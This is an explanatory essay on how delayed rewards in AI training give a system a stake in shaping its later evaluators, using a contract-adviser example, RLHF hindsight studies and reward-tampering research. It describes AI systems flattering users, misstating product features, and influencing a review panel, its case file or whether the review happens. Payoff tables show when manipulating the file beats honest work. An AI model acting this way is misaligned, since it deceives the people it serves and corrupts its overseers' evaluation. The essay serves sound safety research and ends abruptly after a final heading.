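# Delayed rewards as an incentive for AI systems to shape their future evaluators

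## Immediate and later verdicts in the training of an AI system

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behaviour and adjusting the systems so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score comes from an overseer, which may be a person, a panel or a model. The overseer can rate a piece of advice as soon as it appears, based on how good it looks, or wait for more evidence, such as a client following the advice and losing money or a careful reader finding a mistake.

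Later verdicts catch errors that immediate ones miss, but they also leave the system's score for past work undecided for a time. If the system keeps acting during that time, it may be able to affect who reviews its work, what record the reviewers read, and their frame of mind when they read it. The problem of delayed rewards is how much of the later information developers can use in training, and what they have to give up to use it safely.

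### Reinforcement learning

Training by score is usually called reinforcement learning. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as an exchange between an agent, the system being trained, and an environment, everything the agent deals with. The agent has a *policy*, a rule that turns what it has observed so far into an *action*. The environment returns a new observation and a *reward*, which is a number. For a chess program, an action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. For a chatbot, an action can be a whole reply. An *episode* is one run of this exchange from a starting state to an end, after which the next run starts afresh. A game is an episode, and so is a conversation, though nobody knows in advance how long a conversation will last.

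Ordinary training aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards from now until the end of the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is fifteen steps ahead and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps ahead. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent "completely myopic". Training that credits each action only with its own reward is called myopic optimization. If the length of an episode is fixed and known, developers can set γ = 1, so that a reward at the end counts in full for the first action.

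In training, the reward is a quantity in a calculation rather than something the system receives and enjoys. In one common family of methods, the training program runs the policy, records the actions and rewards, and then changes the policy's parameters so that actions that preceded an unusually high return become more probable in similar situations and actions that preceded a low one become less probable. Saying that a system has an incentive to do something therefore means, at a minimum, that doing it would raise the return and that training will tend to strengthen the behavior if it ever occurs. The incentive exists whether or not the finished system also has something like a desire for reward.

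The hard part is deciding which actions the change should apply to. A chess program that loses after sixty moves receives a single result, and any of those moves could have caused the loss. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define this problem of *credit assignment* as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They give two reasons why an outcome may come long after the action that mattered. Sometimes the action needs others to follow it. In a standard test task, for example, the agent has to pick up a key early on, but the key is useless unless the agent later opens the door. In other cases the early action has already determined the outcome, which takes a while to appear, and what the agent does in between makes little difference. Behavioural psychologists call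 this second case delayed reinforcement. It causes trouble because most methods assign credit by recency, so they strengthen whatever the agent was doing shortly before the reward arrived.

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, uses "incentivized episode" for the span of time over which training directly pressures a model to care about consequences. This span may differ from what a developer calls a unit of training, such as one conversation or one task. If a score that arrives next month is part of the return for what the system does today and every day until then, the incentivized episode includes that month, whatever the developers call it. Training can also produce a model with goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode, but training does not directly pressure the model to have them.

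### Rewards that come from human judgement

Developers ask people to judge outputs such as advice, because no rule determines whether advice is good in the way that the rules of chess determine who has won. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators typically see two outputs and choose the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and use its predictions as the reward.

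Evaluators usually give their rating when the interaction ends. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that a rating at that moment is partly a forecast. The value of shopping advice, for example, depends on what the customer buys and how the purchase turns out, and neither has happened yet when the conversation ends. The forecast rests on beliefs that the conversation helped to form, so the system can raise its rating by making the evaluator too optimistic. Liang and colleagues express this as a difference between two expected values. One averages over possible futures using the human's beliefs after the conversation, and the other uses the predictions of a separate model of the world, which need not have access to the conversation.

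In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define *reward hacking* as achieving a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. If evaluators score agreement above accuracy and a chatbot therefore learns to tell them what they already believe, it is hacking its reward.

### An adviser, a judge and a panel

Suppose an organisation has to decide whether to renew a large contract with a supplier. Its AI adviser submits a written argument for renewal, and a judge on the staff has one hour to review it. The judge suspects a problem with the cost projections and checks what the hour allows, but cannot refute the argument. If the adviser's reward depends on the judge's verdict, the adviser gets a high reward, even though an argument that nobody can refute in an hour may still be wrong.

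Now suppose the developers delay the reward by thirty days. A panel then re-examines the argument using a case file that contains the argument, the documents it relied on, and notes on what has happened since. By this time, the panel knows whether the supplier delivered on time. The panel's verdict becomes the adviser's reward for the argument.

During those thirty days the adviser keeps answering questions from staff, drafting memos and summarising correspondence with suppliers. Some of those summaries may end up in the case file, and some of the people who ask it questions may end up on the panel.

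### Slow review, hindsight and late payment

The phrase "delayed reward" tends to cover three differences between the panel and the judge. The panel has had longer to think, it has seen the consequences, and its reward reaches the training program a month after the action. Any one of these can occur without the other two.

The first case is a *slow review*, which takes a long time but uses only the information available when the adviser wrote its argument. The organisation seals the case file on the day of submission and keeps any news of the supplier from the panel. The panel can still spend four weeks rebuilding the cost projections and consulting specialists, and it may well find the flaw that the judge only suspected, but it cannot learn that the supplier's factory later burned down. Farquhar and colleagues allow such reviews in their own training method, where the overseer's approval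 may come from prediction markets, tournaments or entire research projects, provided that it does not draw on the actual outcome of the agent's action.

The adviser's incentives depend on how much it does between the action and the verdict, not on how long the review takes, although a slow review often delays the reward too. Farquhar and colleagues note that slow forms of approval can be part of offline training, where judging does not have to keep up with a running system. The developers could collect the adviser's arguments, end each episode at submission, and give the reviewers all the months they need. The adviser then takes no action between argument and verdict that the verdict could reward. The developers could also train a reward model on a few hundred finished slow reviews and use it to score each new argument within seconds, which would remove the wait but introduce the reward model's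 own mistakes.

A *hindsight verdict* is a judgement by someone who has seen what happened after the action. It can still come quickly, because some consequences arrive within the hour, as when the supplier calls to reject the terms while the judge is still reading. Liang and colleagues use simulated consequences instead of real ones. In their method, after a real or simulated user has acted on a chatbot's advice, a language model acting as a world model generates a plausible outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought has the resolution they asked for. The evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating. In the main experiments the evaluator was also a language model, standing in for a human, so the whole sequence from advice to rating took place on a computer, without waiting for real events. For the contract, the judge would be shown a simulated month of dealings with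 the supplier within the same hour. The judge could then look back on the contract, but would not learn any facts that the simulator lacks, and the simulation would include an event such as a factory fire only by luck.

*Late payment* is the simplest of the three. The judge reaches a verdict within the hour, without knowing the outcome, and logs it. The training program reads the log thirty days later. Researchers have done a good deal of theoretical work on this case in reinforcement learning, because it is common in engineering. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, mention online shops, which learn of a sale long after making the recommendations that led to it, and wearable devices, which have to send their data to another machine for heavy computation. In their model, the learning algorithm receives the record of each episode,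 including its rewards, after a random delay following the episode's end. They assume that the delays are independent of one another and have a finite average.

Under those assumptions the damage is modest. Howson and colleagues measure it in *regret*, the total reward the learner misses compared with the best possible policy. For the class of algorithms they study, delay adds a term to the bound on regret that grows with the average delay, the length of the episode and the number of possible states and actions. Apart from logarithmic factors, this term does not grow with the number of episodes, so its share of the total shrinks over a long training run. *Posterior Sampling with Delayed Feedback for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) also assumes that delay does not affect the episode itself, only when later episodes can use its record. In both models a late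 reward slows learning but does not change the size of the reward. Likewise, the adviser cannot change the number the judge wrote down by anything it does during the month, unless it can get at the log.

The panel, by contrast, has not yet set a reward on the day the adviser submits its argument. The *delayed rewards* that cause difficulty are those whose amount remains undecided for some time while the system continues to act. Slow review or evaluation in hindsight can create this situation if the adviser keeps working in the meantime and its training counts the eventual verdict toward its actions during that period.

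Because the adviser has contact with the panel or the file during the month of waiting, its situation is closer to the key and the door, where what the agent does later helps decide what the earlier action was worth. A favourable summary of the supplier's correspondence on day twelve, for example, can help decide whether the argument of day zero earns a high reward. Without that contact, the wait would be delayed reinforcement as Pignatelli and colleagues describe it. The argument would already be sound or unsound, and nothing that happened afterwards would affect its score.

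Suppose the adviser takes 500 actions in the thirty days, and the developers use ordinary training over the whole period with γ = 0.99. A verdict worth 1 then adds about 0.007 to the credit for the original argument and about 0.90 to the credit for an action taken ten steps before the panel meets. With γ = 1, the verdict counts in full for the argument and for each of the 500 later actions. Over many episodes, most of this credit averages out, because most actions, such as writing a memo about parking spaces, don't affect what any panel decides. Actions that do push verdicts upward keep their credit, whether they informed the panel or misled it.

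This gives the adviser what the technical literature calls a *control incentive* on the panel and the file, meaning that it could gain reward by setting them directly. The developers can remove the incentive by returning to the judge's one-hour verdict, but then training would no longer take account of the faulty cost projections that a month's work would have exposed or the deliveries that never came. They can also take the adviser out of the organisation until the panel has met, but that leaves them without an adviser for a month after every piece of advice. They would like to know whether they can use the panel's knowledge in training without giving the adviser a reason to influence the panel or alter its file.

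## The case for rewarding on what is learned later

The panel's knowledge is worth the trouble only if it makes a better reward than the judge's first impression. One reason to think it does is that, after an hour's reading, the judge can tell whether the argument is clear, confident and hard to refute, but has to guess from those signs whether the supplier will deliver. Training on that guess strengthens whatever produces the signs, and advice can have them without being good.

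OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT‑4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered people. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to its *expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had held the flattery in check.

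Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that the problem grows as AI systems move into fields their evaluators don't know, because non-experts fall back on fluency, confidence and length. Consequences take less expertise to judge. Someone who can't audit a cost projection, for example, can still count late deliveries. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, goes further, arguing that approval without hindsight would be uncompetitive. Farquhar and colleagues, whose method keeps observed outcomes out of the reward, have an answer to the demand for hindsight.

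### New evidence and the passage of time

People evaluate options poorly before they have lived with the effects, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) notes. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how much evaluations can change once the effects are known. Expert reviewers had already scored a set of research ideas about language models as written proposals, some from human experts and some from an AI system. The study assigned 43 of these ideas at random to researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying one out and wrote up the results. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

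Before the experiments, reviewers gave the AI system's ideas an average of 6.00 out of 10 for expected effectiveness, against 4.83 for the human ideas. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The AI ideas also fell significantly further on novelty, excitement and overall quality. They ended up below the human ideas on all four measures. With so few projects, that reversal could be chance, but the evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead is stronger. Scores before and after were only weakly related in most cases, and for excitement about the AI ideas the relation was moderately negative. A developer who had trained the system on the early excitement scores might therefore have made its ideas worse.

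The reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea, so poor execution probably doesn't explain why the AI ideas did worse.

Those reviewers had something new to look at, whereas Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, studied whether verdicts on untried ideas change over time. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two surveys, a median of 23 days apart. Six of the ideas in each survey came from an AI system. The seventh was written by a human and appeared in both surveys, but the participants did not know it would be repeated.

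The average rating of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the data are compatible with no general shift, and "drift" is a strong word for this result. There is clearer evidence that individuals rate inconsistently. The reliability of the overall rating was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their earlier score. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a single person's rating has to move by about 4.4 points before anyone can confidently call it a change of mind. The relative weight that participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change detectably.

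Zhang and colleagues also fitted an automatic evaluator to the ratings from the first survey and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. The new batch scored 0.29 higher. After subtracting each participant's change in rating for the unchanged idea, they found a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They conclude that the improvement did not last. But the interval also includes a real gain of 0.29, so the safer conclusion is that the experiment could not separate an improvement in the ideas from a change in the raters.

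This study shows that the later ratings were different from the earlier ones, but not that they were better. The participants saw no results between the two ratings, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how the ideas turned out, so there is no standard for judging which rating was more accurate. This doesn't count against slow review, since a panel that spends four weeks rebuilding cost projections does far more than repeat a half-hour survey. But it does mean that a developer can't expect much from waiting alone. In the study by Si and colleagues, the verdict improved because of the experiments.

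### Simulated consequences

Those experiments took more than 4,000 hours of expert work and produced verdicts on 43 ideas, but training by reward needs thousands of verdicts. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences, and their experiments are the most direct comparison of immediate and hindsight ratings as training signals.

Immediate ratings can reward exaggeration as well as good advice, and when no product in the shop meets the customer's needs, exaggeration is the only way left to earn a high rating. In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three on offer has. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claims that two of them have it.

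Liang and colleagues built three advice tasks of this kind: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. In each, the chatbot sees a table of prices and eight features for three options, with some features marked as unspecified. The customer has one firm requirement but cannot see the features, so they have to ask. They then pick an option or leave with nothing. For ordinary RLHF, a language model playing the customer compares conversations from two shops and picks the service it prefers. For the hindsight version, it makes the same comparison after the simulator shows how the decision turned out. Each task used 10,000 such comparisons for training.

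Because the experimenters know the table, they can also calculate a *true utility*, which is not used in training. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the requirement. If the purchase meets the requirement, the true utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, it is 0.77 if a customer pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438.

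In the shopping task, which used the small open model Llama-2-7B as the chatbot, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and lowered true utility to −0.71, and the advice got worse as training went on. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. These figures come from a method that keeps generating new replies and scoring them with a reward model. With a method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons, true utility was −0.51 for immediate ratings and 0.18 for hindsight ratings. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern.

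The simulator in these runs was a much larger model than the chatbot. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own model instead, true utility was still positive, at 0.12. The effect also appeared outside shopping. On questions from the TrustLLM benchmark that test whether a model makes things up, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

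All of those customers were language models. For the human study, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online. Half shopped with a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half with one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

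| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is the paper's best evidence for using later verdicts. At the end of the conversation, people liked the two chatbots about equally, and for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, users' ratings had no significant correlation with how well they had actually done. Collecting those early ratings more carefully would not have separated good advice from bad. However, the study only lightly tests how people judge advice after living with its consequences. It took about five minutes, participants did not get to keep a television, and the outcome was a line of text.

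There is also a mathematical result behind the method. If the evaluator sees N steps of what follows, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards possible in one step. The error shrinks towards zero as N grows, but it can do so slowly. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 100, and the bound is about 73 after 30 steps and about 5 after 300. The result also assumes an evaluator who, apart from random slips, judges correctly whatever has happened so far. It covers errors that come from not having seen enough, and leaves out errors that come from a biased judge.

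### What the chatbot can still influence

A chatbot trained this way has very little to gain from the kind of influence open to the contract adviser, because it can affect the verdict only through the advice itself. It has no month between advice and rating in which to draft summaries or talk to members of the panel, and there is no real reviewer it could reach.

Liang and colleagues keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so the chatbot cannot make the simulator treat a television as 8K by saying that it is. But the simulated customer still reads the conversation and chooses based on it, and the outcome that the evaluator sees depends on that choice. Much of this influence is legitimate, since advice is supposed to change what people do. But by steering the choice, the chatbot also influences which facts the evaluator learns.

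One of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong. A customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest possible price. Two models have them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings presents the $950 machine as the only one that qualifies, and the customer buys it. In hindsight the advice looks fine, because the racks do adjust and the evaluator never learns about the cheaper machine. The true utility is still 0.81, although the customer paid $180 too much because of a false statement. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also test a version in which the evaluator gets the full information. That is easy when the experimenters wrote the table, but in the contract case nobody will ever find out how a rival supplier would have performed.

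Another limitation is that customers who bought nothing in the human study learned nothing new before their second rating. Training on such ratings would therefore score any advice that ends in no purchase on impressions alone. Even evaluators who have seen the outcome still remember the conversation, including how pleasant it was.

Training on a simulator's forecasts can favour advice that happens to do well where the simulator is wrong. If a simulator were too optimistic about small suppliers, for example, an adviser trained on its forecasts would learn to recommend them without ever having influenced it. The shopping task left little room for this, because the outcome mostly depended on looking up a feature. Liang and colleagues reason that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation, because the simulator's mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, and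 this is right as far as persuasion goes.

### Whether an outcome can be flattered

Rewards based on real outcomes don't depend on a simulator that could be wrong. Kazeev and Phan grant that systems may game their evaluations under any target, but hold that "an outcome referent, unlike a rater, cannot be flattered". They argue that this leaves the narrower gap between an outcome and its measurement, which developers can narrow further by fixing the measure before the system produces anything, checking the steps of the work as well as its result, and using proper scoring rules.

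A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 70% chance that the supplier delivers on time, and its penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the delivery is on time and 0 if it isn't. If it reports 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.21. If it reports 1, to please the people who favour renewal, its expected penalty is 0.30. The penalty depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so persuasive wording can't reduce it.

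The arithmetic assumes, though, that the forecaster cannot affect the event or the record of it. If the adviser also keeps the delivery log, it can forecast 1, enter the delivery as on time and take a penalty of 0. Flattery cannot change when the lorry arrived, but the training program calculates the penalty from the log entry. How far Kazeev and Phan's claim holds therefore depends on who or what produces the measurement. For a formal proof checked by a program, the gap between the fact and the record is small. For a contract, a panel has to decide whether a delivery held up by a storm counts as late and whether three late deliveries in a month make the renewal a mistake. Its verdict is again a rating by people, who know more than the judge did but whom the system has had longer to influence.

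Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that their proposal would have a problem even with perfect measurement, because some lies improve outcomes. A patient who hears an exaggerated account of a treatment may be more likely to keep taking it, so a system graded only on health would learn to exaggerate. This problem did not show up in the shopping task because lying about a product usually led to a bad purchase. Kazeev and Phan in effect concede that the reward cannot depend on outcomes alone. They propose making honesty a constraint that no outcome can outweigh, and auditing it by comparing the confidence a model expresses with its internal probabilities.

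For most chatbots, the later verdict will come from users rather than from a record such as a delivery log. After the GPT‑4o episode, OpenAI announced that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". After two months, a user knows things they did not know after two minutes, such as whether the advice worked. But they have also spent those two months talking to the chatbot, which may have influenced how they judge it.

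## How a later verdict gives the system a stake in the review

The contract adviser is in a similar position to that chatbot, because it spends a month working among the people and documents that will decide its reward. The claim that this gives it a stake in the review rests on five premises:

1. The adviser's reward for its argument depends on the panel's later verdict.
2. The verdict depends on who the panel members are and what they think, on what the case file contains, and on whether the panel meets at all.
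3. The adviser's actions during the month can affect these things.
4. Training credits those actions with the verdict.
5. Training finds the actions that raise the verdict and strengthens them.

If all five premises are true, training will strengthen actions that raise the verdict by changing the panel, the file or the chance of a review, even when the original argument was bad. The conclusion fails if any premise is false, so developers can intervene at any of the five.

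### The verdict and what it depends on

The experiments with hindsight ratings show why developers want to use later verdicts, though they can avoid the problem by ignoring them. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal to take rewards from profit, exam results, health measurements and many other real-world quantities, some of which aren't known for months. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) cites several projects that already train forecasting systems on realised events, market outcomes or delayed labels. It also points out that a forecast can be right by luck or wrong despite good evidence, so rewarding outcomes alone may reinforce shortcuts. It discusses rubrics, which are written criteria for good work, as a source of faster feedback.

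The second premise seems weakest where the reward comes from an outcome, because, as Kazeev and Phan argue, a system can game the measurement of an outcome but not the outcome itself. They would add checks on the process, such as whether the system gathered the right facts, reasoned coherently and changed its view when the evidence changed. For a formal proof, a program can do the checking, and the premise is close to false. For the contract, a person has to do it using a record that the adviser wrote much of.

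How much the adviser gains from preventing a review depends on the reward it gets without one. Suppose the training program records the judge's one-hour approval as a provisional reward of 1 and overwrites it when the panel reports. If the panel approves flawed arguments 30% of the time, a review lowers the expected reward for a flawed argument from 1 to 0.30, so cancelling the meeting raises the expected reward by 0.70. If a missing review counts as 0, the adviser gains by ensuring the panel meets. Developers can therefore reverse this part of the incentive by changing the default reward for a missing review, although that does not protect the file or the panel members.

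### What the adviser can reach

The obvious defence is to seal the file and keep panel members away from the adviser. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, grant that isolating or encrypting the reward process is one way to prevent tampering, but they expect sufficiently capable systems to find ways around most defences. A simpler difficulty is that the review will draw on the people and documents the contract adviser helps with every day.

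Developers can see which contacts matter by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, which maps what can affect what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it decides.

For the adviser, a single square can stand for its policy over the whole month, and a diamond for the panel's verdict. The main paths to the diamond are:

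- policy → soundness of the argument → case file → verdict
- policy → summaries of correspondence → case file → verdict
- policy → opinions of future panel members → verdict
- policy → whether the panel meets → verdict
- weather → supplier's deliveries → case file → verdict

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram with one decision allows an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to a reward. The file, the panel's opinions and the meeting are all on such paths, but the weather isn't, because no arrow leads to it from the adviser's policy.

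The adviser would still gain from good weather if it could arrange it. Economists and decision theorists would say that the weather has *value of control*, meaning that an agent able to set it could get more reward. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object that this notion is too broad, because a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's resignation, even if it can't bring that about. They therefore define a control incentive more narrowly, requiring that the agent's decision can also affect the variable. In their example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has a control incentive on attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects test results, but not on whether students fall ill, because the decision doesn't affect that.

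In symbols, an agent has a control incentive on X if, for every policy that maximises its expected reward, there is some situation and some alternative decision d for which

E[U_{X_d} | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

U is the total reward under the agent's actual policy. U_{X_d} is the reward the agent would get if X took the value that decision d would have given it and everything else stayed the same. Suppose the adviser writes a favourable summary on day twelve but could have written a neutral one. Under the definition, the adviser has a control incentive on the file if replacing the favourable summary with the neutral one would change the expected verdict, with the argument, the deliveries and the panel's opinions left unchanged.

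Influencing the panel and influencing the file correspond to two forms of tampering that Everitt and colleagues illustrate with small grid games. In the first, an agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area, but its reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past a tile that represents the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1, and it earns the most reward by setting both to +1 and collecting everything. This is *reward function tampering*, and it corresponds to changing how the panel judges. In the second game, the reward function is correct but depends on what the agent's camera shows, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on the lens. This is tampering with the reward function's *input*, which for the adviser is the case file.

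A diagram can also suggest a repair. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The system may gain by making its users' opinions more extreme and easier to predict. If it is instead rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences, changing their opinions no longer increases its reward. This repair works only if the model accurately predicts what the original users would click, without including the effect of earlier posts.

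However, an arrow means only that one thing *may* affect another, so a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that it is present. The diagram also doesn't show how large the effects are, and its accuracy depends on the developers' causal knowledge. If they forget that staff ask the adviser which people are free to sit on the panel, the diagram will lack an arrow and the system will look safer than it is.

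### What shaping the file is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much damage is possible when the adviser can influence its own review. Suppose the panel approves sound arguments with probability 0.70 and flawed ones with probability 0.30, but the adviser can raise both probabilities to 0.90 by shaping the file. An approval gives the adviser a reward of 1. Careful work makes the argument sound but reduces the reward the adviser earns elsewhere by 0.10, for example because it answers fewer questions from staff. Shaping the file reduces that other reward by 0.05.

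| Adviser's behaviour | Chance of approval | Cost | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument, honest file | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Flawed argument, honest file | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Sound argument, shaped file | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Flawed argument, shaped file | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Careful work carries a penalty of 0.10. If the file is honest, training still reinforces careful work because it raises the chance of approval by 0.40. If the system shapes the file, careful work does not raise that chance. The policy with the highest reward is to submit a flawed argument and shape the file.

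The developers also lose the information they waited a month to get. If half of all arguments are sound, 70% of the approved ones are sound when the file is honest, but only 50% are when the file is shaped, the same share as before the review.

This result depends on how much shaping narrows the gap between good and bad work. If shaping raised flawed arguments only to 0.75 and sound ones to 0.90, the payoffs would be 0.70 for careless work and 0.75 for careful work. The adviser would again do better by working carefully, but it would still benefit from shaping the file. Audits could also help. If the panel rejects the argument whenever auditors catch the adviser shaping the file, they need to catch it about 28% of the time before careful, honest work becomes the best policy.

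### Credit for actions during the wait

This affects training only if the adviser's actions during the month receive credit for the later verdict, as they do in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the AI counselling system that *PsyEvo* (2026) describes, an early reply that builds rapport can receive credit for how the session ends, even if the reply itself scored modestly. *PsyEvo* does not isolate how much difference this makes. But if clients gave the final rating, rapport could raise it either by helping them or by making them more lenient, and training would reward both effects.

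With discounting, a month's delay can make the verdict too small to be worth influencing, but it shrinks the incentive for careful work by the same factor. Suppose the developers discount by 0.9 a day, so that a reward of 1 received after thirty days is worth 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042, on day zero. The day-zero gain from shaping the file for a flawed argument then falls from 0.60 to 0.025, which is less than the 0.05 the system gives up to shape it. The gain from careful work falls from 0.40 to 0.017, which is also less than the 0.10 the system gives up to do that work. If the developers make the verdict 24 times larger to restore the reward for careful work, they also restore the reward for shaping the file.

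At shorter delays, discounting can remove the incentive to work carefully but leave the incentive to shape the file. With an honest file, careful work is worth the effort only if the panel meets within 13 days. Shaping the file to favor a flawed argument is worth the effort for delays of up to 23 days, if the adviser makes that effort on day zero. Careful, honest work is not the best policy at any delay.

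The adviser can also shape the file the day before the panel meets instead of on day zero. The gain of 0.60 is then discounted only once, to 0.54, and shaping the file still lowers the adviser's reward by 0.05.

Delay can reduce manipulation when honest behaviour is rewarded immediately. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies an agent that can misreport its private information to influence how another party will treat it later. That party waits ℓ rounds before using the report. Misreporting reduces the agent's reward in the current round, while its future gain is at most 2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ), where B bounds the size of the rewards. With γ = 0.9, a 30-round delay lowers this limit from 20B to about 0.85B, while the immediate loss stays the same. The adviser's case is different because the rewards for good work and for shaping the file both arrive with the same late verdict.

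### Whether training finds these actions

An incentive in a diagram describes what the best possible policy would do, but training may never reach that policy. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to build incentives into personal AI systems while they run, argues that an incentive outside a system's decision problem has "zero elasticity", meaning it doesn't affect behaviour. The adviser cannot decide to influence a panel if it doesn't know that one exists.

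Training can teach the adviser to influence the panel's verdict even if the adviser never decides to. Suppose the adviser sometimes mentions late deliveries in the first line of a summary and sometimes in the last, for no particular reason. If panels approve slightly more often when late deliveries come last, training will make that placement more common over many episodes. The adviser can learn this habit without representing the panel, the verdict or the reason the habit works. Everitt and colleagues likewise leave open whether tampering requires advanced causal reasoning.

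This reply is convincing for small biases that ordinary work will produce by chance. It is much less convincing for a plan whose steps may be useless without each other, such as getting a friendly manager onto the panel and then drafting the brief that the manager will read. A system is unlikely to find such a plan except by reasoning about the review, and only experiments can show how often trained systems do that.

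### Explanation and manipulation

The adviser is supposed to influence the panel in some ways. A clear summary of three hundred letters helps the panel judge the contract, but it affects the verdict through the same causal path as a misleading summary. Developers therefore need a way to distinguish manipulation from explanation.

Academic peer review has the same problem now that AI systems both write papers and review them. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records, and defines manipulation of an evaluation as an attempt to influence it without a corresponding improvement in the scientific evidence. Hidden instructions to AI reviewers, which researchers have found in public manuscripts, clearly fit this definition. Changes in presentation are harder to classify. If they raise a paper's score while its scientific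 content stays the same, the reviewer is sensitive to presentation, but Wang and colleagues caution that this does not show whether the new version is manipulative or just clearer.

One way to distinguish honest explanation from shaping the file is to check whether the influence depends on the quality of the work. Honest explanation should help a panel approve sound arguments and reject flawed ones. Suppose good summaries raise the panel's approval rate for sound arguments from 0.70 to 0.85 and lower it for flawed ones from 0.30 to 0.15. If writing the summaries reduces the payoff by 0.05, the payoffs are 0.70 for a sound argument and 0.10 for a flawed one, so careful work is rewarded more than before. Shaping the file, by contrast, raised both approval rates to 0.90. Developers cannot apply this test to a live case because they would already need to know whether the argument is sound. They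 can apply it to old contracts with known results or to arguments in which they have planted mistakes.

However, influence can be unacceptable even when it leaves reviewers better informed. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents whose only reason to affect their users' feedback is to learn more about what the users want. Such an agent might still interrogate a user by force. The test also uses averages, so an adviser could pass it while misleading the panel about one type of contract.

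Economists have long studied this problem among employees. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called such behaviour *influence activities* in 1988. Employees often have information that managers need for decisions about promotions or budgets, but they also care how those decisions turn out, so they take time from their jobs to lobby and polish their credentials. A manager who stops listening prevents this waste but also loses their information. Milgrom and Roberts argue that an organisation can therefore benefit from restricting access to its decision makers, limiting their discretion, or reducing how much employees gain or lose from a decision. The equivalents for the adviser are keeping it away from the panel, giving the panel fixed criteria, and attaching less reward to the verdict. The last also weakens the reward for good work, as discounting did.

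### What truthful answers would not prevent

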